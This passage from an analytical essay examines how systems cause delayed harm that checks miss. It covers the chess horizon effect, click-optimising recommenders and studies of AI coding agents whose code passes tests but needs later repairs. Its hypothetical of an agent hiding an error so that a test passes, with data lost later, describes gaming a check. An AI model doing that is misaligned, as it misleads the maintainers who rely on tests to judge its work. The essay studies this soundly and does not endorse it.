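Programmers already knew that scoring a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces was misleading, so their programs searched past the normal limit until no important captures remained, a method called *quiescence search*. It didn't help in the bishop example, because the move that traps the bishop is a pawn advance that captures nothing.

Richard Greenblatt's well-known chess program from the 1960s had another safeguard. Whenever it found a new best line, it searched that line two half-moves further to see whether the advantage lasted. This exposes the threat to the bishop. But Berliner pointed out that the extra search would still miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and concluded that merely shifting the horizon could not solve the problem.

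Berliner suggested recording each danger that the search found and looking for it again at the end of every line. A safety checker could similarly record that a transformer is overheating and require evidence that it has recovered by the end of the window, instead of checking only that it hasn't failed yet.

Later programs also searched further after checks to the king, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect in 1992. Friedel describes a position in which Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead gave up four pawns, one after another, to postpone the rook's capture, and ended with a draw. Modern programs find a forced win in a second or two.

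Chess programs are strong evidence that a system can cause delayed harm without having a goal that extends to when the harm occurs. Programmers know the program's objective exactly, and they can run a deeper search from the same position to see whether the mistake disappears. But these mistakes make the program itself lose games, so programmers could see the problem and had good reason to fix it. They would have had less reason if the mistakes had harmed someone else.

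### Recommenders that optimise clicks

A recommender's mistakes mostly harm its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded at each step for engagement, such as a click. In the paper's clickbait model, a system that optimizes only for the next step keeps choosing misleading headlines. YouTube's interest in longer horizons suggests that this problem also occurs in practice, although it doesn't show how much users were harmed.

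Click records are a poor way to measure that harm. Clicks reflect a user's current tastes, including any changes that months of recommendations have caused. People who leave in disgust stop producing clicks, so average engagement among the remaining users can rise while the platform loses its audience.

A platform could learn more by randomly assigning users to a recommender with a short or a long horizon. A year later, it could compare how many people in each group still use the service and what they think of the content they saw. The comparison would have to include people who had left.

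Longer goals are also harder to rule out here than in chess. Many recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise total engagement over many steps, so they aren't short-sighted. Even when a system learns only to predict the next click, its engineers may keep whichever version does best over several weeks. This kind of selection made some of the learners studied by Krueger and colleagues behave as if they had longer goals.

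If a recommender counts only the next click, and no check limits what it can show, the disappointment it causes is incidental harm. That could change if the platform added a check, such as removing any article that drew many complaints within a day. The recommender would then favour articles that took longer to disappoint people, and the check would delay some of the harm. Records of clicks and departures alone would not distinguish this delayed harm from incidental harm.

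### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents, which are language models that write and change software with little supervision, come closer to the situation of a planner facing a check. An agent typically submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into its shared code. Before the merge, automated tests usually run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The tests don't cover what happens when somebody needs to change the code three months later.

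A coding agent's task normally ends when it submits its change. Its goals may still extend past that point, because short training tasks can leave longer-term goals in place. But a bug that appears a month later is weak evidence of such a goal, since human programmers also introduce bugs by accident.

Tests miss many problems even when code is first submitted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who wrote each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68 percent of them, so METR measured the AI changes against that figure. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.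 METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025, so current agents may do much better. The study shows that code can pass its tests and still be faulty, but it does not show how much trouble the faults would cause later.

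### Building on code that an agent wrote

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested under controlled conditions whether later tasks are harder when they build on an agent's code. They deleted parts of working programs, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the same tests as the human original. An agent then attempted a further task in the same program, starting once from the human version and once from the agent's version. Any systematic difference in success had to come from something the original tests had not detected.

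The experiment covered four models and four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer of the later tasks when they built on agent code. The largest drop was from about 45 to 32 percent. Agents did better on agent code in three combinations and equally well in one.

Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which may not matter until someone needs the program to do something new.

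Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They also discarded agent versions that already solved the later task, which could make agent code look slightly worse than it is. Their study is still the most direct evidence that two pieces of code can pass the same check and have different later effects.

An experiment with human programmers found no such difference. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others, each randomly assigned one of these versions, then extended it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code were not significantly slower, and their work was of similar quality.

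The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents came into use, and a person guided the AI throughout. People may also cope with odd code better than the agents in the other experiment did. The two results are therefore compatible, but they are a reason not to assume that all AI-written code is harder to maintain.

### Following agent code in real projects

Other studies have followed code after real open-source projects merged it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared 2,012 merged pull requests by agents with 4,063 by people, looking for later pull requests that repaired earlier ones.

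All three teams compared agents with people working on the same projects. The hazard ratios below compare how quickly the event happens to agent and human lines, with a figure above 1 meaning sooner for agent lines. The odds ratio compares the odds that a repair follows:

| Study | Later event | Agent | Human | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Someone changes the line for any reason | 28.0% | 34.5% | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
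| Xia and Miller | A bug fix changes the line (percentages are for 180 days) | 4.0% | 2.7% | Hazard ratio 1.51 (1.06–2.16) |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A confirmed repair follows within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% | Odds ratio 1.62 (1.10–2.39) |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Developers change code for many reasons, such as adding a feature, so a changed line isn't necessarily faulty. Xia and Miller also found no significant difference in how often people changed agent and human lines overall. In their data, bug fixes, the changes most closely tied to harm, affected agent lines at a higher rate than human lines, while changes to formatting, releases and build settings affected them at a lower rate. They also ran a security scanner on each change, and it found serious weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agent code. These weaknesses were there from the start, but a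 test that checks only whether a feature works would not find them.

The evidence on repairs is less secure than the table suggests. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed their data in 88 ways to see how much the method affected the result. In 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, people changed code by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, sooner than human code. That result appeared in 3 of 22 comparisons when the analysis accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

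They also applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data. The hazard ratio for repairs was 0.68 when simple keyword rules identified them and 1.37 when a language model did. Neither figure differed significantly from 1. After correction for labelling errors, about a quarter of the changes to both agent and human code fixed defects.

This weakens Xia and Miller's result but doesn't refute it, because they studied different projects and their labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100. It doesn't test the result by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who had a language model confirm most of the repairs and checked its accuracy against human judgements. But their comparison includes only 74 agent pull requests and 95 human ones that needed repair. Agent code probably needed somewhat more repairs in some projects, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

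The harm can also build up across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added code much faster at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 percent and stayed high, and the code became more complex.

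He et al. attribute much of the increase in warnings to the amount of new code, so the code may not have been worse line for line. In their statistical model, the extra warnings and complexity appear to have slowed later work. This can happen even if every change passes its tests, just as one-minute agents can each obey their own limit and together empty a reservoir.

### Whether the tests delayed the harm

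None of these findings requires an agent with long-term aims. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the faulty code also opened 69.6 percent of the repairs. This may be because developers who use an agent once tend to use it again, which is a simpler explanation than agents leaving bugs to create work for themselves. And in the data that Rahman and colleagues re-analysed, people made 87.7 percent of all later changes to agent code.

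It is much harder to tell whether the tests delayed the harm or merely failed to prevent it. Suppose an agent's first attempt crashes on an empty file and fails a test. The agent adds a line that hides the error, the test passes, and the program loses data a month later. Here the test delayed the harm. If the agent had written the faulty line on its first attempt and no test covered it, the tests would merely have failed to prevent the harm. In both cases, the project's history would show the same merged code and later repair.

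Comparing agents with people doesn't settle this either, because both usually have to pass the same tests. Researchers would need the agent's rejected attempts, which would show whether a failed test led it to the version that caused trouble later. The follow-up studies don't cover these attempts because they begin when a project merges the code. Researchers could also give the same agent the same task with and without the tests. If the tests delay some failures, then without them more of the agent's code should fail early and less should fail late.

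Passing tests is also much weaker than having a formal guarantee, because tests try only particular inputs. Requiring a proof that no input can make the program lose data would have ruled out the agent's second attempt in the example. The record of agent code is therefore weak evidence of how often harm would follow a formal guarantee, but it shows that work can pass a check and cause trouble later without anyone intending it.
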